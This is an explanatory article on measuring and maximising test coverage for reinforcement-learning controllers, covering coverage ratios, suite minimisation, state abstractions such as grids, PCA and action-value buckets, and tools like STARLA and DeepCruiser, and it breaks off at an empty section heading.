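# Maximum coverage with the fewest test cases in testing learned controllers

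## What maximum coverage with the fewest tests means

A learned controller, also called a *policy*, is a function that repeatedly reads the state of its surroundings and returns an action, many times a second if it drives a car. It learns its rules through training, usually reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and comes to favor the actions that brought higher rewards. Before engineers deploy such a controller, they want to know whether it ever does something dangerous, but they cannot run it in every situation it might meet. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives three reasons: the state space is huge, each test run takes substantial resources, and the algorithms are black boxes. In *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous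 Vehicles*, Tahir and Alexander (2021) describe the number of possible inputs for self-driving cars as "so large as to be effectively infinite".

Testers therefore draw up a finite list of things that ought to happen at least once during testing, and measure coverage as the share of the list that their tests get through. Tahir and Alexander use such a list to choose which inputs to run and to decide when to stop. Runs take time, so testers also want few of them. "Maximum coverage with the fewest tests" combines both goals, and nearly every word in the phrase has more than one meaning in the literature.

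### One test of a learned controller

The standard mathematical model of a controller's environment is the Markov decision process. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software tool for testing policies, defines it as a tuple $(S, A, R, P)$, where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, $R$ is the reward for a step, and $P$ is the rule, possibly random, that determines the next state from the current state and action. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history does not affect what happens next. The controller may see less than the full state. For example, a car's cameras do not show tyre wear, which affects where the car ends up.

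A test case is an initial state of the environment. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) describe the test procedure in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*. The tester sets the environment to the initial state, and the controller then observes, decides and acts for at most $M$ steps. The resulting sequence of states and actions is called an episode, and a rule called the oracle determines whether it passed or failed. In an example from Gross and colleagues, a spaceship starts at high altitude with little fuel, and the oracle checks that it lands without crashing or running out of fuel.

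After a test starts, the controller and the environment determine what happens. A tester who wants the car to end up close behind a braking lorry has to find an initial state or a configuration of the environment that leads to it. Some researchers take more control. The test cases in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) script the weather, a pedestrian and the vehicle ahead at every time step, though the tester still only influences what the controller does.

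The oracle deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the driving experiments of Ul Haq and colleagues and found an undocumented switch in the code. It set whether the program detected collisions with the simulator's sensors or inferred them from distances between objects. They ran the same random test generator against the same driving model twenty times with each setting. On a left-turn road, the sensors registered an average of 9.2 collisions with the vehicle ahead per run of the generator, while the distance rule registered none. In most of the collisions, the computed distance came close to the threshold of zero without crossing it, so the oracle missed them.

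An oracle can also flag a failure that no controller could have avoided. For example, if a test case starts the car at motorway speed one metre behind a stationary lorry, it will crash whatever the controller does. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an unsolvable test case gives no information about the policy's quality. Its method runs a set of behaviourally distinct policies on each candidate test and keeps the tests that at least one policy solves and many fail.

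### The list and the ratio

A *safety requirement* is a condition on the controlled system, for example that the car never hits the vehicle in front. A *test requirement* is a situation that the tests should cover, for example at least one episode in which the car goes from a medium to a short distance behind the vehicle in front while closing fast. Violating a safety requirement indicates a problem with the controller, whereas an unexercised test requirement shows only that the testing is incomplete.

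*UCov* (2014) defines a test requirement as an execution pattern that a test case must satisfy or cover. A coverage criterion produces the full list of requirements; *Generic and Effective Specification of Structural Test Objectives* (2016) defines it as a systematic way of deriving test objectives from any given program. For ordinary software, the criterion usually lists parts of the source code, such as every statement or every branch. Even testers who design tests without looking at the code tend to judge them by code coverage afterwards, according to Whalen, Rajan and colleagues in *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing*. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, because one pass through the network executes practically all of its code whatever the input. *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL* (2024) still lists the adequacy of tests for learned policies as an open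 question. One workable answer is to group the controller's situations into a modest number of abstract states and use those states, or the steps between them, as the test requirements.

Take a controller that keeps one car behind another. Sort each moment by the gap (far, mid or near) and by how fast the gap is closing (slow or fast, with slow including a gap that grows). That makes six abstract states:

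- A: far, slow closing
- B: far, fast closing
- C: mid, slow closing
- D: mid, fast closing
- E: near, slow closing
- F: near, fast closing

Drawing such boundaries for a real system is a separate problem. Suppose the car can make eight transitions between these states: 1 A→B, 2 B→D, 3 D→C, 4 C→A, 5 D→F, 6 F→E, 7 E→C and 8 C→E. Suppose also that the tester has three candidate test cases, T1, T2 and T3. The table shows the episode each one produces, leaving out time spent within a single abstract state.

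| Tests | Episode | Transitions exercised | States covered | Transitions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | A B D C A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| T2 | D F E C E | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| T3 | A B D F E C | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 8 |
| T1 and T2 | | 1 to 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| T1 and T3 | | 1 to 7 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 8 |
| T2 and T3 | | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 8 |

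Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Testing for Specification Coverage*, write the ratio in the last two columns as

$$K(C,T) = \frac{|R(T,C)|}{|C|}$$

$C$ is the set of test requirements that the criterion lists, and the bars count members, so $|C|$ is 6 if the list holds the abstract states and 8 if it holds the transitions. $T$ is the test suite. $R(T,C)$ is the set of requirements in $C$ that at least one test in $T$ exercises. For a single test $\tau$ the corresponding set $R(\tau,C)$ is that test's footprint, and the suite's set is the union of the footprints:

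$$R(T,C) = \bigcup_{\tau \in T} R(\tau,C)$$

A suite can be small because coverage counts the union of the transitions its tests exercise. T2 and T3 both exercise transitions 5, 6 and 7, which count only once in the numerator. Together the two tests cover six transitions, although their separate counts add up to nine.

Bartocci and colleagues apply the ratio to a formal requirement on a small system with two inputs and two outputs. They translate the requirement into an automaton, a diagram of locations and transitions that tracks how close a run is to satisfying or breaking the requirement. Two tests of three time steps each cover 60% of the locations and 36% of the transitions (three of five and five of fourteen, inferred from the percentages). Both tests pass, even though the system breaks the requirement on some inputs. In this case, at least, the low transition coverage shows that much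 of the automaton is still unexplored.

A coverage score also depends on which requirements the tester lists. Six abstract states have 30 ordered pairs of distinct states. If the tester had listed all 30 as required transitions, T1 and T2 would exercise every transition the car can make and still score 8 of 30, about 27%. The other 22 are infeasible requirements, which no run can exercise. A score of 27% can therefore result from a poor test suite or from a list with many infeasible requirements. Published criteria differ on whether they exclude such requirements. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a state-action coverage for controllers that divides the number of distinct state-action pairs in the tests by the number of possible pairs. This definition does not guarantee that a controller can produce every pair.

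The table also shows that the smallest suite depends on the coverage criterion. It is T3 alone for abstract states, but T1 and T2, without T3, for transitions.

### Which problem the phrase names

Even with a fixed criterion, the phrase does not define a definite problem, because "maximum" and "fewest" conflict. The smallest suite is empty, and coverage is highest when the suite contains every test the tester can run.

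One repair is to require full coverage and find the smallest $T$ with $K(C,T) = 1$. When the tester starts from an existing pool of tests, the requirement usually becomes to cover whatever the whole pool covers. *Scalable Similarity-Aware Test Suite Minimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes this approach for ordinary software. It states the task as an integer linear program, which has a linear objective over whole-number choices (keep this test or drop it) and linear constraints. The constraints are statement coverage and the ability to detect faults. The objective is to minimise both the number of tests and the similarity among those that remain. The paper uses reinforcement learning only to solve the integer program.

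The reverse problem is to find the suite of at most $b$ tests with the largest coverage $K(C,T)$. This suits a team with a set number of simulator slots before a release. In the running example with $b = 1$, the best choice is T3, which covers five of the eight transitions.

Under a third reading, the goal is to find all the best trade-offs between coverage and number of tests. A suite belongs to this set, the Pareto front, if no other suite beats it on one measure without losing on the other. For transitions, the front contains T3 (one test, 5 of 8) and the pair T1 and T2 (two tests, 8 of 8). Yoo and Harman named the idea in the title of their 2007 paper, *Pareto Efficient Multi-objective Test Case Selection*, which *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) cites. Even in this small example, the best single test is not part of the best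 pair. A tester who runs T3 and later gets money for one more run can cover at most seven transitions, by adding T1, whereas planning for two runs from the start would have allowed all eight.

Authors often state the double aim and then solve one of these problems without saying so. *The Complexity of Coverage* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Majumdar, 2008) introduces the task as hitting as many groups of states as possible with a minimum number of tests. It then formally defines two more precise questions, whether a run can visit at least $m$ groups at all and whether it can do so within $k$ steps. The question without the step limit is solvable in polynomial time if the tester controls every move and can always bring the system back to its start. The question with the step limit is NP-complete for graphs in general, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that answers every case efficiently.

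Ul Haq and colleagues likewise ask for "a minimal set of test cases" that makes a driving system violate as many of its requirements as possible. Their algorithm prioritizes finding violations, and it keeps the shortest test it finds for each violated requirement. With six requirements, the suite has at most six tests. It may still not be the smallest, since the algorithm can keep two short tests where one longer test would have violated both requirements.

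### What counts as small

Counting tests is the simplest measure of a suite's size, but the count can easily be lowered without reducing the amount of simulation. Suppose a fourth test case started in D and produced the episode D C A B D F E C E, which takes all eight transitions in eight steps. The suite would shrink from two tests to one, but the simulator would execute as many steps as it did for T1 and T2. Eight steps is the minimum, since each step exercises at most one transition. The smaller suite would save only the time needed to start a second run, which matters little if starting a run is quick.

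For this reason, some authors count steps. *Reward Augmentation in Reinforcement Learning for Testing Distributed Systems* (2024) plots the number of distinct abstract states against time steps instead of episodes. It tests networks of cooperating computers and uses learning only to choose the test inputs. Ghasemi et al. (2026), who generate suites for systems modelled as graphs, state their goal as greater coverage with smaller test cases, which means reducing the size of each test.

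When simulation is slow, testing effort is better measured in hours than in number of tests. A single run in the driving simulator CARLA took Ul Haq and colleagues five minutes on average, and their evaluation took more than 600 hours. Giamattei and colleagues spent 720 hours on theirs: three test generators on three roads, with twenty repetitions of four hours each. At five minutes a run, four hours hold about 48 runs. Gross and colleagues mention running thousands of simulated landings for their spaceship, which is reasonable in a lightweight simulator. At five minutes each, a thousand runs would occupy one machine for three and a half days, and the team would have to repeat them every time it retrained the controller.

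Hours also include the time spent measuring coverage, which a count of tests or steps leaves out. MDPFuzz, the testing method that Mazouni and Gotlieb re-examined, scores each episode by how unfamiliar its states are, which requires evaluating roughly two probability densities for every step. When the simulator is fast, that overhead can noticeably reduce the time available for running tests. A method may therefore look efficient when measured in tests but inefficient when measured in hours, so a comparison between two methods should first state its unit.

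### When a requirement counts as covered

People also talk about covering the safety requirements, which is confusing because they use the phrase for at least three different achievements. We can call these *linked*, *reached* and *violated*. Suppose the safety requirement is that the controller avoids a collision whenever the gap is near and closing fast (state F).

In the bookkeeping sense, a requirement is linked if somebody has assigned a test to it. *Requirement-Based Testing* (2024) notes that engineers usually derive test cases from functional specifications and document them with the requirements they are supposed to check. Regulated industries take these links seriously, and the standard for airborne software, DO-178C, demands them. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that the links remain necessary even when reviewers have found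 that a model reflects every requirement correctly and tests have shown the code to be equivalent to that model. According to the paper, it isn't enough to conclude that the code must then implement all the requirements "somehow". But a link doesn't guarantee that the test exercises the requirement. If the tester assigns T1 to the requirement about F, the table of links is complete even though T1 never enters F.

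T1 even passes. Staats, Whalen and colleagues, in *Eval. of Coverage Metrics for Reqs-Based Testing*, discuss the same problem with an aircraft display that must show certain cues when the autopilot is engaged. They define requirements coverage as having at least one test per requirement whose execution causes the requirement to be met. A test that leaves the autopilot off qualifies, but it meets the requirement in a way they call "not particularly illuminating". *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) calls such runs vacuous and proposes reporting them to the user, since a testing campaign may otherwise consist mostly of uninformative passes.

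A requirement is reached if some episode enters the situation it describes. T2 and T3 both enter F, so either is enough. Bartocci and colleagues similarly ask that at least one test exercise each requirement "in a meaningful way". *Online Test Synthesis From Requirements* usefully separates the tester's two tasks: the tester steers the system toward a given state for coverage while monitoring the run for violations. Both tasks have to work. Murugesan, Whalen and colleagues describe a stricter measure for program code, checked coverage, which counts a statement only if its execution contributes to an outcome that an oracle checks. In the driving experiments, the distance rule's tally stayed at zero while cars were running into the vehicle ahead, which shows why such a measure is useful.

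Several papers on autonomous driving also use "coverage" to mean the share of requirements that the tests make the controller violate at least once. Ul Haq and colleagues score test suites this way, using six requirements for the car: stay in lane, hit no other vehicle, hit no pedestrian, hit no fixed object, arrive in time, and obey the traffic lights. Giamattei and colleagues call this share the coverage of requirements, and count it as 100% if each requirement is violated at least once within four hours. In their replication of the original study, no generator caused violations of more than four of the six requirements on any road, and none made the car hit a fixed object.

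That last zero could mean that the driving model is good at avoiding traffic lights and signs, or that the generators are bad at making it hit them. Violated coverage can't show which, and a flawless controller keeps it at 0% however thorough the testing. It measures the success of an attack, so it makes no sense to average it with linked or reached coverage, or to compare it with them. Even 100% would leave many failures undiscovered, because the algorithm of Ul Haq and colleagues stops targeting a requirement after the first violation. Once the search finds that a car leaves its lane in fog, it stops looking for other conditions, such as low sun, in which the car may also leave its lane.

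A suite can reach 100% linked and reached coverage and still miss every failure. Suppose T2 enters F with a gap of nine metres, closing at four metres per second. The controller brakes gently and the car drops back into E. Another episode, outside the suite, enters F with a gap of six metres, closing at nine metres per second. To avoid a collision, the car would now have to brake at almost seven metres per second squared, but this controller never learned to brake harder than five, so the car hits the one in front. Both episodes went from D to F, so they exercised the same test requirement, which the suite of T1 and T2 had already covered.

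## Turning a controller's behaviour into abstract states and transitions

In the car-following example, two boundaries on the gap and one on the closing speed produced six abstract states. A real controller needs a rule that assigns every state it could meet to exactly one group. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write this rule as a map

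$$\phi: S \to S^{\phi}$$

where $S$ is the set of concrete states and $S^{\phi}$ is the set of abstract states, usually a much smaller one. Two concrete states $s_1$ and $s_2$ share a cell when $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$, and from then on a coverage score cannot register any difference between them. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about control: a policy that sees only abstract states cannot treat two merged states differently.

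Much of the theory of such maps comes from research on making learning more efficient. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) asks that an abstraction preserve near-optimal behaviour, that an algorithm can construct it efficiently, and that it reduce planning or learning time. Testers need a map that puts states from which the controller fails in different cells from states in which it succeeds. A map can meet Abel's criteria and still be poor for testing, because two states may call for the same action, and so belong together for learning, while the controller gets the action right in one and wrong in the other.

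### From episodes to a graph

Once the map exists, the rest is bookkeeping. The tester runs the controller, logs the concrete state at every time step, replaces each logged state with its cell, and draws an arrow from each cell to the next one. Each arrow is an abstract transition, and the tester counts how often it occurs. Du, Xie and colleagues, in *DeepStellar*, a 2019 paper on testing neural networks with memory, turn the counts into probabilities:

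$$\Pr(\hat{s}, \hat{s}') = \frac{\text{number of steps from } \hat{s} \text{ to } \hat{s}'}{\text{number of steps that start in } \hat{s}}$$

Here $\hat{s}$ and $\hat{s}'$ are abstract states. The three car-following tests leave cell D three times, going twice to F and once to C, so the estimated probability of going from D to F is 2/3.

That figure is a plain ratio from three tests, with no margin of error, and it may be far from what happens on a road. *DARSY* (2026), a tool that builds controllers from recorded data, replaces each estimate with an interval and guarantees, with a stated probability, that all the intervals are correct at once. This lets it give a lower bound on how often the new controller will meet its specification.

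The time step also affects which transitions are recorded. If the tester logs the state every tenth of a second, most steps will stay within a cell. DeepStellar counts these steps as transitions, but the car-following table left them out. With a reading every two seconds, the car may seem to jump from A to D because it passed through B between readings. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same time step. In a simulator with random elements, the same initial state can also produce a different path on each run. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by making the random seed part of the test case.

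The finished graph contains paths that no test has followed. The car-following graph includes the path A→B→D→F→E→C→A, but in the recorded episodes, the only car that went from C to A had entered C from D. The only car that entered C from E and then left went straight back to E. Cars arriving from E may always be in a part of C from which they cannot reach A, but the graph doesn't show whether this is true, because a cell doesn't include how the car got there. Du and colleagues accept this and describe their model as an over-approximation of the observed behaviour.

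### A grid over the state variables

The simplest map needs a list of $d$ state variables, a lower and an upper bound for each, and a number of intervals $m$. It returns $m^d$ box-shaped cells. A value $x$ between bounds $lb$ and $ub$ falls into interval number

$$i = \left\lfloor m \cdot \frac{x - lb}{ub - lb} \right\rfloor$$

counting from zero, and the cell is the list of these numbers, one per variable.

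In Cart-Pole, a standard benchmark, a cart slides along a track and must keep a pole upright. The state has four variables: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In the version that Zolfagharian and colleagues use, an episode ends when the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre or the pole leans more than 12 degrees. With ten intervals per variable, each position interval is 0.48 units wide, so a cart at 1.3 falls into interval 7, counting from 0. This gives 10,000 cells and almost 100 million ordered pairs of distinct cells. The end-of-episode rule bounds position and angle but not the two velocities, so the tester has to take velocity bounds from recordings and decide how to handle values outside them.

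A grid is easy to interpret. An empty cell might show a tester that no test has had the cart near the right edge and moving right, and the tester can then try to create one. The method also needs no access to the neural network. However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. The highway simulator in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kusari, 2020) describes each vehicle by two coordinates, two velocities and a flag for whether it is present. Five vehicles have twenty continuous variables, and dividing each into ten intervals gives $10^{20}$ cells.

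*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) studies controllers that divide the state space into a grid of boxes and take one fixed action throughout each box. The test grid can use the same boxes, so one visit to a box reveals the action everywhere in it, but an ordinary neural network may change its action anywhere inside a box. Even a constant action can have different results within a box, depending on where the cart or car starts.

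### Projecting the states before dividing them

One way to avoid exponential growth in the number of cells is to reduce the states to two or three dimensions before laying the grid. Kusari's measure, *approximate pseudo-coverage*, does this with t-SNE, an algorithm that arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that near neighbours stay close together. The method collects states from $k$ episodes in a buffer, reduces them to two dimensions, lays a regular grid over the result, and marks every cell that contains at least one point. It then empties the buffer, runs another $k$ episodes and adds the newly occupied cells to the count. The coverage is the number of occupied cells divided by the total number of cells. It is "pseudo" because a higher value is better but 100% does not mean complete coverage, and "approximate" because a cell counts as full even if it holds a single point.

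Kusari applied the measure during training to check whether the controller was encountering enough variety in the simulator. In one condition, training alternated between initial states that a search tree picked from unexplored regions and slightly changed versions of the initial states that had earned the most reward. Over fifty runs of Cart-Pole, this raised pseudo-coverage by 19.5% and reward per episode by 42.3% after 1,000 episodes. The paper doesn't test whether higher pseudo-coverage is associated with finding more failures.

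t-SNE also computes a new layout for each batch, so the same state may land in a different place each time. The published description of the algorithm includes a step that adjusts the grid's limits between batches, but none that aligns the layouts. A second batch of identical driving could therefore occupy new cells and raise the score. Empty cells are also of little help to the tester, because t-SNE can't map a point on the plane back to a state the tester could set up.

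Principal component analysis (PCA) largely avoids both problems. It finds the directions along which the recorded states vary most, keeps the first few, and discards the rest. The resulting formula is fixed, so it maps new states consistently. But the directions with the most variation are not necessarily the most relevant to danger. If recorded gaps range over forty metres and closing speeds over only a few metres per second, the first direction will be almost entirely the gap, unless the tester rescales the variables beforehand. Keeping only that direction would discard the closing speed, which determines whether a nearby car is dangerous.

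### Grouping states by the controller's own action values

Many controllers estimate an action value $Q(s,a)$ for each available action: the total reward they can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. They then take the action with the highest value. Zolfagharian and colleagues use these numbers to define cells in STARLA, their tool for finding failing episodes. They considered three kinds of abstraction from the learning literature:

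- $\pi^*$-irrelevance merges states that have the same best action.
- $Q^*$-irrelevance merges states that have the same value for every action.
- Model-irrelevance merges states that give the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each abstract state.

$Q^*$-irrelevance was chosen because it is finer than comparing best actions and reflects what the controller has learned to tell apart. The star stands for the optimal policy, but a tester has only the trained network's estimates, which can be wrong.

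Action values are decimals, so a rule that requires exact equality merges almost no states. The approximate form merges two states if their values differ by less than a tolerance $\epsilon$ for every action. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this form to find human-readable descriptions of states. However, it is a poor fit for dividing states into cells, because similarity within a tolerance is not transitive. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 1 and three states have values 4.4, 5.2 and 6.0 for some action. The first two values differ by 0.8, as do the last two, so both pairs are within the tolerance, but 4.4 and 6.0 differ by 1.6. No grouping of the three states is consistent with all three comparisons.

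STARLA therefore sorts the values into buckets of width $d$. In state $s$, the value of action $a$ falls into bucket number

$$b_a(s) = \left\lceil \frac{Q(s,a)}{d} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Two states share a cell if their bucket numbers agree for every action.

With $d = 1$, the value 4.4 rounds up to 5, while 5.2 and 6.0 both round up to 6. Every state now belongs to exactly one cell, but the boundaries between cells are arbitrary, so 4.99 and 5.01 fall into different cells although they are almost equal.

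STARLA uses the cells to predict failures and to combine episodes. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, learns to use the set of cells an episode visits to predict whether the episode fails. A genetic algorithm then creates new episodes, favouring those with low reward, a high predicted probability of failure, and a small margin between the controller's first and second choices of action. It creates many of them by joining the start of one episode to the end of another at a point where both are in the same cell. Simulation takes a lot of computation, so STARLA doesn't run the joined episodes during the search. It runs the final set afterwards to check which are possible and really fail.

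Zolfagharian and colleagues compared STARLA with random testing on Cart-Pole, where the cart fails by running off the track, and on Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley and fails if it crosses the left border. With 5,441 episodes each on Cart-Pole, STARLA found 2,367 failing episodes on average and random testing found 1,789. With 2,948 episodes each on Mountain Car, they found 466 and 390. STARLA needs 1,500 random episodes to get started. When these were counted toward STARLA's total, it still found more failing episodes, but by a smaller margin, with 2,861 against 2,291 on Cart-Pole and 657 against 591 on Mountain Car. All four differences are statistically significant.

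However, these controllers fail very often. In random testing, the first failed in 33% of episodes and the second in 13%. The paper attributes this to standard reward functions that do little to discourage these failures, and expects far fewer in real systems. An advantage of 11% to 32% over random testing when failures are this common is little evidence of how STARLA would perform on failures that occur once in a hundred thousand runs. The comparison also counts failing episodes, many of which may share a cause. The paper acknowledges that random testing could find more failures in a fast simulator, because it can run many more episodes in the 65 to 89 minutes that STARLA took on average.

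I would be cautious about the replays as well.

When the controller deviates from the planned episode during a replay, the tool replaces the controller's input state with the planned one and checks whether it then takes the planned action. The paper justifies this by the similarity of the two states: in Cart-Pole, 94% of the pairs had a cosine distance below 0.25. But that limit allows an angle of up to 41 degrees between the two state vectors, and cosine distance ignores their lengths. Some of the failures may therefore depend on giving the controller an inaccurate state.

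### Learning the abstract states from data

A recurrent neural network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next as a kind of memory. Du, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *DeepCruiser*, built an abstract model from these numbers. Their subject was a speech recognizer, Mozilla's DeepSpeech, but the recipe would suit a controller with memory. It takes a trained network and a sample of its training data, and has four steps:

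1. Run the sample through the network and record the hidden state after every step. DeepSpeech's has 2,048 numbers, and a fifth of the training data produced about 90 billion of them.
2. Use PCA to reduce each hidden state to $k$ numbers, three in the experiments.
3. Divide each of the $k$ ranges into $m$ equal intervals, which gives $m^k$ cells.
4. Draw an arrow for each recorded step from one cell to the next, and count.

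DeepCruiser produces a Markov decision process with separate transition probabilities for each group of inputs. DeepStellar, which came a year later, pools the inputs and produces a Markov chain, a graph with one set of transition probabilities per cell. Both papers illustrate this with the same drawing of three runs over four cells. In DeepStellar's model, one cell has four outgoing transitions with a probability of 1/4 each. In DeepCruiser's model, one of the two inputs leads from that cell to two others with a probability of 1/2 each.

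Later work formed cells in other ways. *DeepSeer* (2023) keeps the PCA step but fits overlapping bell-shaped clusters to the data instead of cutting equal intervals. *DeepCover* (2024) uses K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a set number of centres. It also checks how closely the extracted model reproduces the original network's behaviour, which is sensible to do before using the model to measure coverage.

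*Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) extends this approach to controllers of physical systems, such as adaptive cruise control. It applies PCA and a grid to the physical system's states and rounds the controller's actions to whole numbers. It also gives each state a *robustness* value, which measures how well the system satisfies a safety requirement and is negative if the system violates it. For example, if the requirement is to stay at or below 60 km/h for 30 seconds, a value of −2 means the system violated it. The abstract model therefore includes information about danger, unlike DeepCruiser's.

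An abstract model can also guide further data collection. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2023) learns a first abstract model from recorded runs, computes the policy most likely to solve the task in that model, runs it to gather more data, and learns the model again. The paper leaves evaluating trained controllers to future work.

*DreamTest* (2026) uses a world model instead of cells. This is a network that generates possible continuations of an episode, which are then used to predict which configurations will make the controller fail. On all three of its benchmarks, DreamTest had the highest average prediction accuracy of the methods compared. The paper also warns about failure labels recorded during training, when the controller was still changing, and about searches that start from known failures and find them again. STARLA's random forest learns partly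 from such training episodes, although the tool favours late ones and replays its final results. A world model may well predict failures better, but generated episodes alone do not provide a finite list of test requirements, so a tester who wants to measure coverage still needs cells.

### Two states in one cell

The severe case of the two cars in cell F, with a gap of six metres closing at nine metres per second, ends in a collision because the controller brakes at no more than five metres per second squared. For a gap $g$ and a closing speed $v$, a car behind a vehicle at constant speed has to brake at $v^2/2g$ at least to avoid a collision. This controller therefore crashes whenever $v^2 > 10g$, even if it brakes immediately. On a chart of gaps up to 40 metres and closing speeds up to 20 metres per second, the boundary between safe and unsafe states is a curve from one corner to the opposite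 one, and every cell it passes through contains both kinds of state.

A grid with ten intervals per variable puts the two cars in different cells, but the severe case still shares its cell with safe ones. That cell covers gaps from 4 to 8 metres and closing speeds from 8 to 10 metres per second, so it also contains a car 7.5 metres behind and closing at 8, which needs only 4.3 metres per second squared of braking and stops in time. The curve crosses 19 of the 100 cells. With a hundred intervals per variable, it crosses 190 of 10,000. The share of mixed cells drops from 19% to 1.9%, but there are ten times as many of them, and the tester has a hundred times as many cells to visit. No finite grid of boxes eliminates mixed cells, because the curve is not parallel to the axes.

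Action values could do better because their cells need not be boxes. If the controller has learned that the severe case ends in a collision, its estimated values for that case will be low, and the bucket rule will probably separate the two cars. Otherwise, the controller may give both cars values so similar that the rule merges them. The abstraction is therefore better at separating dangers the controller has learned about than those it has missed, which are the ones a tester most wants to find. Hidden states carry the same risk because they also come from the network under test.

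There is some evidence against this worry. Zolfagharian and colleagues found that each cell in their rules for predicting failures contained physically similar concrete states. One rule predicts a Cart-Pole failure if an episode visits two particular cells and avoids a third. The two visited cells represent the cart being near the right edge with the pole leaning hard to the right, so the controller can keep the pole up only by driving off the track. On Cart-Pole, such rules had a median precision of 98.75%. But the researchers checked only cells that helped predict failures the tool had already found, so other cells may still hide failures it missed.

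*Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024) ranks states by how much the controller's decision there matters, clusters the important ones, and runs tests from a fraction of the states in each cluster. If a cluster gets the verdict "fail", the method treats all its states as safety violations. This overstates the danger in clusters that contain both safe and unsafe states, which is the right way to err. However, the method can still miss unsafe states in a cluster where every sampled state happened to pass.

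### What finer cells cost

DeepCruiser's experiments show how quickly the list grows. The table's last column gives the share of visited cells that the same 100 recordings reached.

| Intervals per axis | Cells in the grid | Cells visited by the training sample | Share of grid visited | Share of visited cells reached by 100 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 553 | 55% | 26.1% |
| 20 | 8,000 | 3,291 | 41% | 20.1% |
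| 50 | 125,000 | 40,589 | 32% | 12.3% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 263,106 | 26% | 5.5% |

Coverage from the same recordings fell from 26.1% to 5.5% as the grid became finer, even though the number of cells they reached rose from about 140 on the coarsest grid to about 14,500 on the finest. A coverage percentage therefore cannot be interpreted without the cell size.

Du and colleagues also made 10,000 slightly altered copies of recordings, for example by adding a little noise or changing the volume, and compared the cells each copy visited with those its original visited. They scored each pair by dividing the number of cells both visited by the number that either visited. On the coarsest grid, more than 5% of the copies scored at least 0.9, so the model barely distinguished them from the originals. On the finest grid, more than 85% scored 0.1 or less, although the alterations were meant to leave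 the speech sounding the same to a person. Du and colleagues count this sensitivity as an advantage, but it is also a drawback for a tester with a limited budget, because almost any small change looks like new behaviour.

Three quarters of the cells in the finest grid stayed empty. A cell may be empty because the sample was too small, because this particular network never reaches it, or because no controller could. Cart-Pole has an example of the last kind. An episode ends when the cart passes the edge, so a cart at the left edge that is moving right must have picked up its speed within the outermost strip of track. With a hundred intervals, that strip is 0.048 units wide, too narrow for a motor of limited force to bring the cart to full speed. The cell that combines the leftmost strip with full rightward speed is therefore infeasible, and finer grids contain more cells like it. A tester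 can still start an episode there if the simulator accepts any initial state, but a resulting failure may be one that no real run could produce.

Listing only the cells that appear in recordings excludes infeasible cells, but may also exclude feasible ones that the recordings missed. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing software agents built on language models, measures coverage without a complete list. Its score approaches 100% more and more slowly as the tests reach new abstract states, and the tester must estimate how many states to expect.

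Cells can also be too fine to be useful. Zolfagharian and colleagues varied the bucket width $d$ and measured how accurately the random forest predicted failures from the cells an episode visited:

| Bucket width $d$ | Cart-Pole: cells | Cart-Pole: accuracy | Mountain Car: cells | Mountain Car: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 195,073 | 63% | 256,826 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 15,206 | 92% | 160,142 | 88% |
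| 1 | 1,035 | 97% | 59,169 | 99% |
| 5 | 134 | 84% | 19,019 | 99% |
| 100 | 4 | 77% | 890 | 99% |

At the finest setting, the predictions were slightly less accurate than calling every episode a pass, which would have been right for about 65% of the Cart-Pole episodes and 80% of the Mountain Car episodes. With nearly as many cells as concrete states, two episodes rarely share a cell, so the forest has little to generalize from. At coarse settings, the Cart-Pole cells merge states whose differences matter.

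The best width depends on the task, partly because $d$ is in units of reward, whose scale differs between tasks. Zolfagharian and colleagues settled on 1 for Cart-Pole and 500 for Mountain Car, where 93 cells still gave 99% accuracy. *SMARLA* (2023), a related tool that monitors a running controller to predict safety violations, worked best with 0.11 for Cart-Pole and 5 for Mountain Car. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) presents the two tools as complementary, but a cell size that suits one evidently may not suit the other.

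### Splitting a cell after mixed outcomes

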